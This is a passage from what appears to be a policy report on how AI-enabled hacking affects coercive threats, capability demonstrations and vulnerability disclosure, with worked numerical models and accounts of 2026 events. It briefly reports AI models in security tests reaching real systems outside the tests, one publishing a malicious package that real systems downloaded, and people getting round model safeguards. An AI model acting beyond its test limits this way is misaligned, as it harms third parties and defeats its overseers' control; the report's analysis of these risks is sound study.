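Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, and each would have an even chance of winning a war. A weak target would lose 30 by fighting and a tough one 10, whoever won. The safe demand is then 60 and the risky one 80.

| Coercer's cost of war | Chance that the target is tough | Best demand | Success rate | Coercer's average gain |
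|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30% | 80 | 70% | 65 |
| 20 | 50% | 60 | 100% | 60 |
| 5 | 50% | 80 | 50% | 62.5 |

The first two rows show that threats can succeed more often against targets with a reputation for toughness, because coercers ask them for less. In the third row, war would do the coercer less harm. Its success rate falls from 100 to 50 per cent, but it gains more on average because it can risk war. This may partly explain why, in Sechser's data, coercers that spent more than their targets on armed forces succeeded 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for other coercers. A demonstration that made a coercer more formidable could likewise lower its success rate and still be worth making.

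The rates are good evidence for the narrower claim that proving a capability often isn't enough. Half of the targets in Sechser's collection that faced a military display did not fully comply, and many states have defied nuclear powers. But a government can't use a success rate to decide whether to give in to a particular threat, because the rate measures how often targets conceded, not what happened to those that refused. Sechser counts as failures both the 1990 American demand that Iraq leave Kuwait and the American demand that Iran free the embassy hostages. Iraq refused and lost Kuwait by force a few weeks into the following year's war. Iran refused and released the hostages in 1981, after the threat of force had faded.

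## Whether AI makes a demonstrated capability last

In most cyber cases so far, people had to find a way into each system themselves and could lose that access once the target knew what to repair. AI models can now find software flaws on their own. An actor whose model keeps finding them could reveal one to support a threat and soon have another, which would weaken the sceptics' main argument. But a target with a similar model could find and repair the same flaws, so it is unclear who gains.

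### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a general-purpose language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it would not make the model generally available. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model could find zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Anthropic held the model back mainly because both attackers and defenders could use these skills, though its formal safety policy did not require it to do so.

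Claude Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Gordon Goldstein writes in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI* that engineers with no security training could ask the model for an attack in the evening and have a working one by morning. Some of the flaws Anthropic described already had fixes, but about 99 per cent of all the flaws the model had found did not.

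Anthropic gave a limited group access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, on condition that members used it only for cybersecurity. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* counts 11 founding partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, plus 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that secure open-source software. Despite the restrictions, at least one outside group got into the model through one of Anthropic's suppliers.

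The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own tests of Mythos Preview and called it a "step up" from its competitors. The model was the first to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network.

### What rivals could infer without a demand

Anthropic made no demand in the announcement and threatened nobody. The results it announced gave evidence about *q* and *H* in the decision rule, but not about *r* or *s*.

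Some readers in China still thought about how a company could profit from such a model. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of Chinese reactions, quotes the technology outlet Founder Park joking that "collecting protection money makes money too". Founder Park imagined Anthropic's chief executive warning the world about hackers and then selling protection to companies that shared his values. It offered no evidence that Anthropic planned this. More tellingly, ChinaTalk found few Chinese observers who loudly doubted what the model could do.

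Analysts in China at the consulting firm IDC had the more practical worry that Chinese companies, being outside Glasswing, would have to find and repair flaws themselves and would stay exposed for longer. This is partly right. Anyone, in China or elsewhere, can install a published fix for open-source software, but Glasswing's members learn of the flaws earlier and can check their own products.

In September Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. In his article, Chen also complained about American export controls and put threats to political security first among six risks, so the article is imperfect evidence of what most worried Chinese leaders.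 But Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* also reports that the best models' hacking ability was changing how Beijing saw the dangers.

Rivals could reasonably infer that American companies could find many flaws in software used worldwide. It was harder to infer that the American government could use those flaws, because the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in March and President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using its technology. Several agencies tested Mythos anyway. An article in Just Security predicted that China and Russia would fear the United States using such models against them, and that this fear would push Chinese companies to catch up and give China more reason to negotiate over AI security.

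American allies were also uneasy. European governments had little access and questioned why a private American company was making decisions that affected their national security. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes anxiety among middle powers and argues that they would do better by working together.

If the United States later made a demand backed by AI-enabled hacking, it would not have to prove that such hacking was possible. A test result also avoids part of the cyber commitment problem, because it can convince a target without revealing flaws in the target's own systems. The target still has to judge whether an AI that succeeded in a test would also succeed against its own networks.

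### The official warnings of 2026

On 22 June the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They also said AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use (Muncaster, 2026, *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*). They told organisations to install fixes faster, disconnect systems that don't need to be online, and plan for some attacks to succeed.

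Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) went further in its annual review in November, calling it "highly likely" that criminals would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. However, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of that review, judged that AI was unlikely to change what hostile actors want. It expected AI to make them faster and more efficient and to let them work on a larger scale. If that is right, AI will do more to raise *q* and *H* than to raise *r*.

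The strongest test evidence came on 1 December in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a simulated company network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* gives the number of successful runs, and Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the typical time and cost.

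| OpenAI model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months building the network, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. Both Astra models also did original security research, forming hypotheses, running experiments and building their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier simulations.

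Both a coercer and its target should be careful about what they conclude from these results. AISI had turned off the safeguards that normally limit what the models will do. The network had automated protection but no security staff, human or AI, to respond to an attack, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The NCSC said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But the NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, though defenders could probably detect such attacks.

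Detection matters less to a ransomware gang than to a state that wants to hold a power grid at risk throughout a long negotiation. The state may have to stay hidden for months, and the test gives no evidence that a model could do that.

### A stock of flaws that refills

A simple illustration with invented numbers shows when an actor could afford to keep revealing flaws. Suppose its model finds *d* usable flaws in a target's systems each month, and the target removes a share *m* of the actor's whole stock each month without knowing exactly what the actor holds. The stock stops changing when the number found equals the number removed, so it settles at

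*stock = d / m*

| Situation | Found each month | Share removed each month | Stock | Share of the stock lost by revealing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People search by hand | 0.5 | 20% | 2.5 | 40% |
| The attacker uses AI | 4 | 20% | 20 | 5% |
| Both sides use the same AI | 4 | 80% | 5 | 20% |

In the second row, the attacker loses little by giving up a flaw to support a threat. In the third row, the defenders have cut the attacker's stock of flaws by three-quarters, but it is still twice as large as before either side had AI. Even if they removed every flaw within a month, the attacker would have 4 new ones.

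The coercer in the third row is in a weaker position than the size of its stock suggests. A flaw lasts five months on average when defenders remove 20 per cent of flaws a month, but only about five weeks when they remove 80 per cent. If the coercer sets a deadline one month away, just 1 of its 5 flaws should still work by then, so its threat depends on finding 4 more in the meantime. To find them, it has to keep its model running and its access to the target open, and the target knows that either could fail.

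Flaws that the defenders' model misses would matter a great deal. Suppose the attacker has a better model and finds 4 flaws a month, 3 of which the defenders can also find. Each month the defenders remove 80 per cent of the flaws they can find, while routine updates remove only 20 per cent of the others. The attacker's stock then settles at 8.75 flaws, of which the defenders can find 3.75 and miss 5. The missed flaws are a quarter of the discoveries but more than half of the stock, so even a modest lead in AI can be valuable against a target that repairs its systems quickly.

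The illustration leaves out some things that could change the answer. Flaws differ in how much damage they allow, and an attacker may need several together. Old software contains a limited number of flaws, so discoveries might slow as defenders repair it, although programmers will add new flaws as they write new code. Revealing one flaw might also help the target find others like it. If a single disclosure led to the loss of 5 of the attacker's 20 flaws, AI would still have made disclosure less harmful to the attacker than it was in the first row, but the harm would be significant.

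### How quickly defenders make repairs

Nobody publishes the monthly rate at which defenders remove the software flaws an attacker could exploit. The available evidence shows that software makers are producing fixes much faster, but it is less encouraging about how soon customers install them.

Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system used on many of the world's servers, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that a British government project used AI to find hundreds of possible security problems in its own live systems.

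A published fix protects only those who install it. Just Security reports that organisations have usually taken weeks or months to do so, while AI could cut the time between discovering a flaw and exploiting it to minutes or hours. The NCSC now asks organisations to fix their internet-facing systems within hours. If defenders could find 90 per cent of the attacker's flaws but install only half of the fixes within a month, they would remove 45 per cent of the flaws instead of 80 per cent, and the stock in the example would be about 9.

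Some important systems will take much longer. Dan Hendrycks told Goldstein that power plants and water systems often go years without updates, because new software may not work with the old equipment or could set off a chain of failures.

Defence is also harder to automate than attack. It is easy to check whether a model's attack has succeeded, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. But a defender changes systems that people are using, and a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that the NCSC's Dave Chismon therefore thought a person still had to judge and take responsibility for each defensive action.

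About six weeks later the NCSC's annual review said the "structural advantage" would remain with defenders, because they own the systems and can watch and change them. These views are compatible because defenders have more control but haven't yet found a safe way to use AI as freely as attackers can. The review also warned that defenders could waste their advantage.

Up to November, officials had not seen a rise in attacks to match the rise in discovered flaws. This may be because attackers often don't need new flaws. Historically, they have exploited only 5 or 6 per cent of discovered flaws, and the NCSC found that even state-linked hackers often used flaws that already had fixes. During security tests in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords. The lack of a matching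 rise in attacks is mildly reassuring, but rivals may be saving their best tools, as Axelrod and Iliev warned.

### How long a lead lasts

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Goldstein reported that OpenAI was about six months behind. Less than eight months later, two OpenAI models had solved a harder test than the one Mythos Preview was first to complete. The capability Anthropic demonstrated in April therefore did not stay exclusive for long. The comparison doesn't show which company was ahead in December, because Anthropic's models had also improved.

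AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects open models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. An order to the developer can't switch off copies already downloaded. According to Just Security, Chinese companies have repeatedly matched American models within months, partly by training on their outputs. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports concern that Russia, Iran and North Korea could also catch up quickly.

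People can benefit without a model of their own. In September Anthropic described a Chinese-speaking group that had used Claude to find several zero-days in a major security product. Anthropic identified two members as undergraduates at a university in Hunan.

Existing targets stay vulnerable when a capability spreads. A hospital that can't repair its systems can still be attacked after a hundred other groups learn how to do it. But each of those groups may find it harder to coerce the hospital, because giving in to one would not protect it from the rest.

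Suppose there is a chance *o* that somebody else will do the same harm anyway. If the harm can happen only once and the other attackers act independently, the most the target should concede becomes

*q × H × (r − s) × (1 − o)*

The convincing demonstration in this report's first table justified a concession of up to 45. If *o* is 0.4, the maximum falls to 27, so the target should refuse a demand of 30. A widely available capability can therefore last for years and still give each holder less leverage than an exclusive one would.

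A leading developer could keep its lead by continually improving its models. Its lasting advantage would then be the ability to stay ahead, and a demonstration made in April is rather poor evidence of who will be ahead the following winter. A rival that expects to catch up soon also has a reason to delay responding to the threat.

### States, companies and criminals

A state with advanced models seems most likely to gain lasting leverage from AI when it threatens a weaker country whose infrastructure is old. That country might remain near the second row of the stock table for years. A rival with its own models and competent defenders would be closer to the third row. In both cases the coercer would still have to show that it was willing to attack and would stop if the target complied. Giving up a flaw might also impress people less than before, because a flaw that a model can find easily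 is weak evidence of either an arsenal or determination.

Criminals depend less on any particular flaw lasting. A gang can attack whichever organisations have been slow to install a fix, then move on to others once those have installed it. Schools, hospitals and small utilities are likely to stay exposed longest, because many can't afford good security or replacements for old systems. Open-weight models should help gangs reach more of them, but using AI to run extortion doesn't make an unknown gang's promises more believable.

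The companies that build the best models have demonstrated the strongest capabilities, but they are badly placed to threaten anyone with an attack because they have known addresses and paying customers, and governments can shut them down. They can, however, decide who gets to use the models.

### Withheld access as leverage

Refusing a target access to a model does no direct harm, but it can be a serious threat if the target relies on the model for protection, or if its competitors and enemies will have it. The model's holder can make the threat believable without revealing a flaw, and can restore access if the target complies. The target can then see whether the holder has kept its promise, though the holder could cut access again.

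Project Glasswing gave Anthropic some of this power, though there is no sign that the company used it to make demands. Anthropic chose the members and set the price they would pay once their free use ran out. But the American government reportedly opposed its plan to add another 70 organisations.

In June the government used its own power more openly. Anthropic had just released two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the Commerce Department ordered the company to block foreign users within days, after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards. The order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States" (*Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models*, The Business Times, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for everyone and called the order disproportionate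 (*US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, Stanciuc, 2026).

The order showed every foreign customer that Washington could take a model away with almost no notice. If the United States later threatened to cut off an ally, the ally would have little reason to doubt Washington's ability to do so. The order itself was not coercion of foreign governments, since its reported aim was to keep foreigners from using the models, not to win a concession.

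This leverage can also fade. China's halt to rare earth exports in 2010 led its customers to pay for production elsewhere, and countries that depend on American models may react similarly. According to Just Security, they could build their own models, use Chinese models alongside American ones, or make a deal with Washington. They can also choose between American suppliers, because OpenAI runs a programme much like Glasswing.

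The lag before open-weight models catch up puts a rough limit on what a holder could demand. Suppose a country would lose 10 units of value a month without access, and an adequate open model will arrive in five months. The country should then concede no more than 50 units to keep its access. But if the best models keep improving and attackers get the improvements too, the country will still be five months behind when the open model arrives, and its losses will continue. How much it should concede therefore depends on whether the older model is good enough to protect it.

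Threatening to withhold access also works mainly against allies. Anthropic already did not officially offer its models in China, so China would have had little to lose from a threat to withhold Mythos. An ally whose banks and power companies use American models every day has much more to lose.

### Capabilities outside cyberspace

Anthropic's reason for holding back Mythos Preview did not apply to chemical or biological weapons. The company judged that, with safeguards in place, the catastrophic risk from the model helping someone produce known weapons of this kind was "very low but not negligible". It thought the risk from new kinds would stay low even if it released the model to everyone, though it was quite uncertain about this.

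A rival could not infer from these findings that anyone had such a weapon, because making and using one takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as the useful answers a model gives in a test. A cyber demonstration is much closer to the capability it is meant to prove, because a model that finds a software flaw can often prove it by exploiting the flaw immediately.

A biological weapon might remain a threat for longer after being revealed than a zero-day would, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop and distribute than a software update. Just Security argues that Glasswing suits cyber risks unusually well because a model that finds flaws can help fix them almost as readily as exploit them. Other dangerous capabilities may need a different response.

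In the same document, Anthropic also assessed whether AI was speeding up AI research, which bears on fears of a decisive strategic advantage. Mythos Preview had improved faster than the earlier trend, but the company attributed this to other causes. It concluded, with less confidence than for any earlier model, that the model could not yet compress two years of progress into one. A rival government might take that doubt more seriously than any list of software flaws, because repairing its own software would not slow the leader's research.

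## What should be disclosed about dangerous capabilities

When Anthropic described what Mythos Preview could do, banks and software companies learned that they had to repair their systems faster. Criminals and rival governments could read the same announcement. Publishing evidence of a dangerous capability helps defenders prepare, but it also makes threats from anyone who has it more credible and shows everyone else what is possible.

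How publication affects threats depends on who has the capability. In this report's first table, a demonstration raised *q* from 0.2 to 0.9, which increased the most a target should concede from 10 to 45. Suppose a published test does the same for the few developers who have the capability, but lowers *q* to 0.05 for everyone else. The target should then concede at most 2.5 to a stranger. In this case, publication makes bluffs easier to dismiss but gives developers who have the capability more leverage. Once anyone can download a similar model, threats from strangers become believable too.

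### Public, limited or no disclosure

One reason to tell everyone is that nobody has a complete list of who needs the warning. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems during security tests. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days later and found three similar incidents. In one of them, a Claude model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded. OpenAI could hardly have known to warn Anthropic privately, because Anthropic had not yet noticed these incidents itself.

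Restricting a capability can also hurt defenders more than attackers. After the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models in June, more than 100 security specialists asked it to reverse the order. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reports that the specialists called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, defenders lost a good tool while attackers could turn to other models.

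Supporters of limited disclosure want defenders to have a head start. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Anthropic's technical account of the model, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) expect AI to favour defenders eventually, but think attackers could benefit first if developers release models carelessly. The drawback is that somebody has to choose which defenders to help. Just Security expects many organisations to move their data to the few large companies with early access. This would improve the organisations' security but concentrate responsibility in those companies. Anthropic loosened its rules in May, and Quartz (2026) reports that members of Project Glasswing may now share the flaws they find with regulators, industry bodies and the public, under the usual norms of responsible disclosure.

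Secrecy makes most sense when the people warned could do little with the information. A software company can repair a flaw in days, but no one can make people immune to a new virus that quickly. In December 2011 an American advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the methods out of two papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. Officials looked for a practical way to send the details only to people who needed them but did not find one, and in March 2012 the board supported publishing revised versions. Limited disclosure needs an institution that can decide who should receive the details, and biology did not have one.

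Sometimes only part of a secret gets out. At a Senate hearing in June 2026, Mark Warner, citing the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The remark gave Congress a good reason to pay for repairs. Every rival also learned from it that the systems were weak, though not where.

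Much of the disagreement about disclosure disappears when people consider a specific piece of information. It is worth telling everybody that models can break into well-defended networks, since defenders can then prepare and rivals would soon find out anyway. Details of an unfixed flaw should go to whoever can fix it. Instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous should usually stay secret, because they help attackers far more than the public.

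### How coordinated disclosure works

Security researchers settled on a compromise for disclosing software flaws long before AI could find them. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and gives them time to fix it. The finder publishes the details once the fix is out or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, a company could leave the flaw unfixed for years while its customers knew nothing about it.

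Deadlines for publishing software flaws vary. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw, or 7 days if attackers are already using it. If the maintainer meets the 90-day deadline, Project Zero waits another 30 days after the fix so that users can install it. For Mythos Preview's findings, Anthropic set an outer limit of 135 days after it reports a flaw.

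It is hard to measure how much publicity speeds up repairs. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) describes dozens of flaws that the firm Alt Security found in software built on a standard that Anthropic introduced for connecting AI assistants to other systems. The five flaws that Alt Security had identified publicly all had fixes, while many that it had reported only in private did not. Publicity may have prompted the fixes, or the fixes may have come first, because a careful finder waits for a fix before publishing.

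### When a government finds the flaw

A government that finds a zero-day may want to keep it secret for spying, police work or an attack. The United States uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in November 2017, to decide whether to disclose such a flaw. The agency that discovers it notifies a secretariat run by the NSA, which tells the other agencies involved. Those with a stake say whether they would disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they disagree, a board that includes the defence, homeland security, commerce and intelligence agencies tries to reach consensus, and votes if it can't.

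The board considers how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage they could do and whether the maker could fix it. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for intelligence or law enforcement. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government normally tells the maker within about a week. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reconsiders that decision every year.

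Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. In its first public count, the government reported that it disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, but not how many it kept secret. The process also exempts some flaws covered by agreements with foreign partners or private sellers, so an agency may be able to buy a flaw on terms that forbid it to warn the maker.

The best-known argument against keeping software flaws secret comes from EternalBlue, an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The agency reportedly used it for about five years. Unknown hackers published it in April 2017, a month after Microsoft released a fix. In May, attackers used it to spread the WannaCry malware, which disrupted British hospitals and which the United States and Britain attributed to North Korea. Slow updates were also to blame, since the fix had been out for two months.

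Reporting security flaws to a government can give it a stockpile of them. Since 2021 China has required companies to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Microsoft warned in 2022 that Chinese state hackers might benefit from this rule.

AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret, because other people are more likely to find them. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study of a private collection of exploits, estimated that outsiders rediscovered about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a year. At that rate, if a government kept a flaw secret for two years, there would be an 89 per cent chance that nobody else had found it. If AI raised the rate to, say, 10 per cent a month, the chance would fall to 8 per cent, and an annual review would come much too late.

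### When maintainers can't keep up

Volunteers maintain a lot of important software, and a model can produce more reports than they can read. Anthropic therefore hired security contractors to check Mythos Preview's most serious findings before passing them on. The checks spare maintainers false alarms but are slow, which is partly why so few of the flaws had fixes in April. Carlini and colleagues said Anthropic might eventually have to relax them.

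The usual disclosure deadlines work badly when a finder reports many flaws at once. Suppose a project can repair 20 flaws a month and receives a report of 100. After 90 days, it has repaired 60 and the finder is due to publish the other 40, which would show attackers flaws they could still exploit. With a 135-day limit, only 10 would remain unrepaired.

The finder could instead report 20 flaws a month. The project could then keep up, but the maintainers would not learn of the last 20 for four months. The deadline would not protect users during that time, because it starts only when the finder reports a flaw.

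A developer with thousands of unreported flaws therefore has a stockpile, even if it didn't want one. It must decide which flaws to report first, much as the American government does, but without other agencies to challenge its decisions. It must also protect the list from theft. The most obvious remedy is to send a tested repair with each report, since models that are good at finding flaws are also good at fixing them. Maintainers would still have to check that the repair doesn't break anything, so this would shorten the queue but not eliminate it.

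### Proving now what can only be revealed later

While the flaws remain unrepaired, outsiders have to take the finder's word for them. A cryptographic commitment offers a partial solution. The finder writes a description of the flaw, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any document into a short string of characters:

*published string = hash(random number + description)*

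The finder publishes the string immediately but keeps the description and the random number secret. After the repair, the finder releases both. Anyone can then run them through the function that produced the string and check that the result matches.

This works because nobody knows a practical way to recover the description from the string, or to write a different description that produces the same string. The random number protects short or predictable descriptions. Without it, a rival could hash a million likely guesses in about a second and see whether any matched.

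Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic published strings computed from documents about some of the flaws that Mythos Preview found, using a standard function called SHA-3. They promised to replace each string with the underlying document once disclosure was complete. One string refers to a flaw in software that keeps a cloud computing service's customers separate from one another. They withheld the product's name because the product was still vulnerable, and they said that the model had not managed to build a working attack from the flaw.

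Once opened, a commitment proves that its maker had a particular document by a particular date, but not that the document is true. Before then, it is no better evidence than an ordinary boast, because a string made from nonsense looks the same. A dishonest finder could also publish a hundred strings based on guesses and open only the ones that turned out to be right, so readers should check how many remain unopened after the deadline.

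Readers also can't verify a claim about thousands of flaws from a few strings. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post, complains that Anthropic's 244-page system card gives no count of zero-days, no breakdown by severity and no false-alarm rate. Anthropic published the figure of thousands elsewhere. To support that figure, Carlini and colleagues report that contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed exactly with its severity rating for 89 per cent. This is useful evidence, but Anthropic paid the contractors and sent them the findings that looked most serious, so the rest may be less impressive.

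An independent auditor could provide a better check by choosing which commitments to open in confidence. Suppose a developer commits to 1,000 serious flaws it claims to have found, and the auditor picks 20 at random. If only half of the 1,000 were real, the chance of all 20 being real would be about one in a million. If 90 per cent were real, the chance would be 12 per cent. An audit of this size would therefore expose a gross exaggeration but might miss a small one.

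### Telling a warning from a threat

Unlike an extortionist, who makes publication depend on payment, an honest finder who sets a disclosure deadline will publish whether or not the maintainer does any favours in return. The deadline can look like an ultimatum, but *r* and *s* are equal in the decision rule, so the maintainer has no reason to concede anything. The maintainer can limit the harm only by repairing the flaw, which lowers *H*.

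Payment alone doesn't make a disclosure improper, because many companies run bug bounty programmes that reward people for reporting flaws. A reward the company set in advance differs from a price the finder demands for silence. In 2016, hackers who had taken data on 57 million Uber customers and drivers demanded money, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme. A jury later convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime.

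Selective access and a refusal to help with repairs are weaker signs. A finder may share details with only a few people so that attackers don't learn them, and may lack the skill to write a fix. The two signs are more worrying together, when someone who could easily help everybody protects only those who cooperate.

The dispute between Anthropic and the security startup Cathedral shows how these signs apply to a messy case. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. Four former staff members of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company a few months earlier.

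Cathedral said the agents exploited weaknesses in ordinary business software from other suppliers. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) lists salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models among the material they reached. Cathedral said it had worked within Anthropic's programme for outside researchers and had looked at as little data as possible. Le Monde Informatique's *Des agents IA accèdent à des données internes d'Anthropic* reports that Cathedral said it had told Anthropic and the suppliers what it had found.

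Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software, so the 12 hours covered only the successful part. It also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the agents had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk, breaking some of the programme's rules and not disclosing everything it had done.

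The published rules don't fully resolve the argument. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* excludes systems that its suppliers own or run, which seems to rule out their software. But Anthropic also has a bounty programme with separate rules, where it tells testers to create accounts with a designated email address, which helps it investigate their reports.

Nobody has reported that Cathedral made a demand or set a deadline, so this was not coercion on the available evidence.

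| Sign | Threat to South Korea's reactors, 2014 | Cathedral, 2026 | Project Glasswing, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Shut three reactors | None reported | None reported |
| Deadline | Christmas | None reported | Only for publishing flaws |
| Selective access | No, posted files publicly | Told Anthropic and suppliers, showed a newspaper its draft report | Yes, about 50 organisations at first |
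| Help with repair | None | Said it reported the flaws | Reports flaws and funds repairs |

Cathedral did have something to gain, since it sells security tools. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that investors valued it at $1.4 billion and that at least three federal agencies had hired it. Anthropic also had a reason to play the incident down, because it was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, a security executive at another AI company who reviewed the findings for *The Washington Post*, thought Cathedral had found significant problems and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His judgement seems fair even if Cathedral broke the rules.

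A friendly test can also raise *q* for actors who had nothing to do with it. In this case, an unnamed American official told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, China might not be far behind.

### System cards and capability thresholds

In a system card, a developer describes a model's abilities and risks and the tests used to measure them. Test scores can convince outsiders that a capability exists without showing them how to use it, but they are easy to misread. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model scored 83.1 per cent on CyberGym, a test of exploiting known flaws, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 per cent. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 built a working attack twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Rivals would think the new model was somewhat better if they saw only the CyberGym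 scores, but they might think it was a different kind of weapon if they saw only the Firefox results.

Developers also leave things out. In its separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had removed some text that could help people misuse the model and some that was commercially sensitive. Both reasons are legitimate, but a reader can't tell which applies to a particular gap. Giving the full text to independent reviewers would help, if they could say publicly whether the cuts changed the conclusions.

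A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer promises stronger precautions, including delaying a release if necessary. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed two thresholds for hacking. A model would cross the first if it greatly strengthened the cyber operations of a state with moderate resources, and the second if it greatly sped up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new flaws. Karnofsky noted that companies had published their own thresholds without explaining how they chose them.

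People can argue about whether a model has crossed a vague threshold, so Karnofsky suggested pairing each threshold with the hardest practical test of the relevant ability. A model that passed the test might still be harmless in the real world, but further testing could not show this, so the developer should act as if the danger were real.

Thresholds also reveal less about a model's capabilities than they appear to. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though its formal policy didn't require it to, so a foreign government watching only for crossed thresholds would have missed one of the year's clearest signs that AI was getting better at hacking. Published thresholds are more useful for holding a company to its promises than for showing rivals what its models can do.

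### How AI signals are misread

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, studied how governments and companies reveal their intentions about AI. Its brief uses the same four kinds of costly signal as Patell and Guest's work on restraint. Two of these are tying hands, such as publicly committing to test models, and sunk costs, such as paying for test facilities.

CSET warns that people can send signals without meaning to, and that companies may see the costs differently from governments. Officials may also misjudge a signal if they know too little about the technology to put it in context. American statements about "democratic AI" are meant to show a commitment to human rights, but they may alienate partners who don't share those values and expose the United States to charges of hypocrisy.

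Signals can also contradict one another. An official in Beijing who looked at the withheld Mythos Preview, the "supply chain risk" label and the order to block foreign users could see caution, a domestic quarrel or an attempt to hoard a weapon. Each reading fits some of the facts, and each would justify a very different response.

CSET finds that messages are more credible when companies and governments say the same thing. It recommends talking with allies and rivals, and rehearsing crises, to learn how each side interprets these messages. It also points out that the choice of channel matters as much as the decision whether to reveal a capability. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line so that they could explain themselves in private. A company's launch announcement is a poor substitute because it also has to impress customers, and it gives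 a rival government no way to ask the company what it means.

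## How states can judge, deter and answer such threats

A government that receives a threat has to estimate every term in the decision rule, usually from poor evidence and before the sender's deadline. Its response will also affect whether anyone threatens it again.

### Judging the threat

A government can start by comparing what the sender has shown it can do with what it threatens to do. The people who threatened South Korea's reactors and American cinemas had shown far less than they threatened. AI makes it harder to dismiss a threat as impossible, because tests have shown that models can take over a defended network. But the government still needs to know whether this sender has such a model and a way into its systems.

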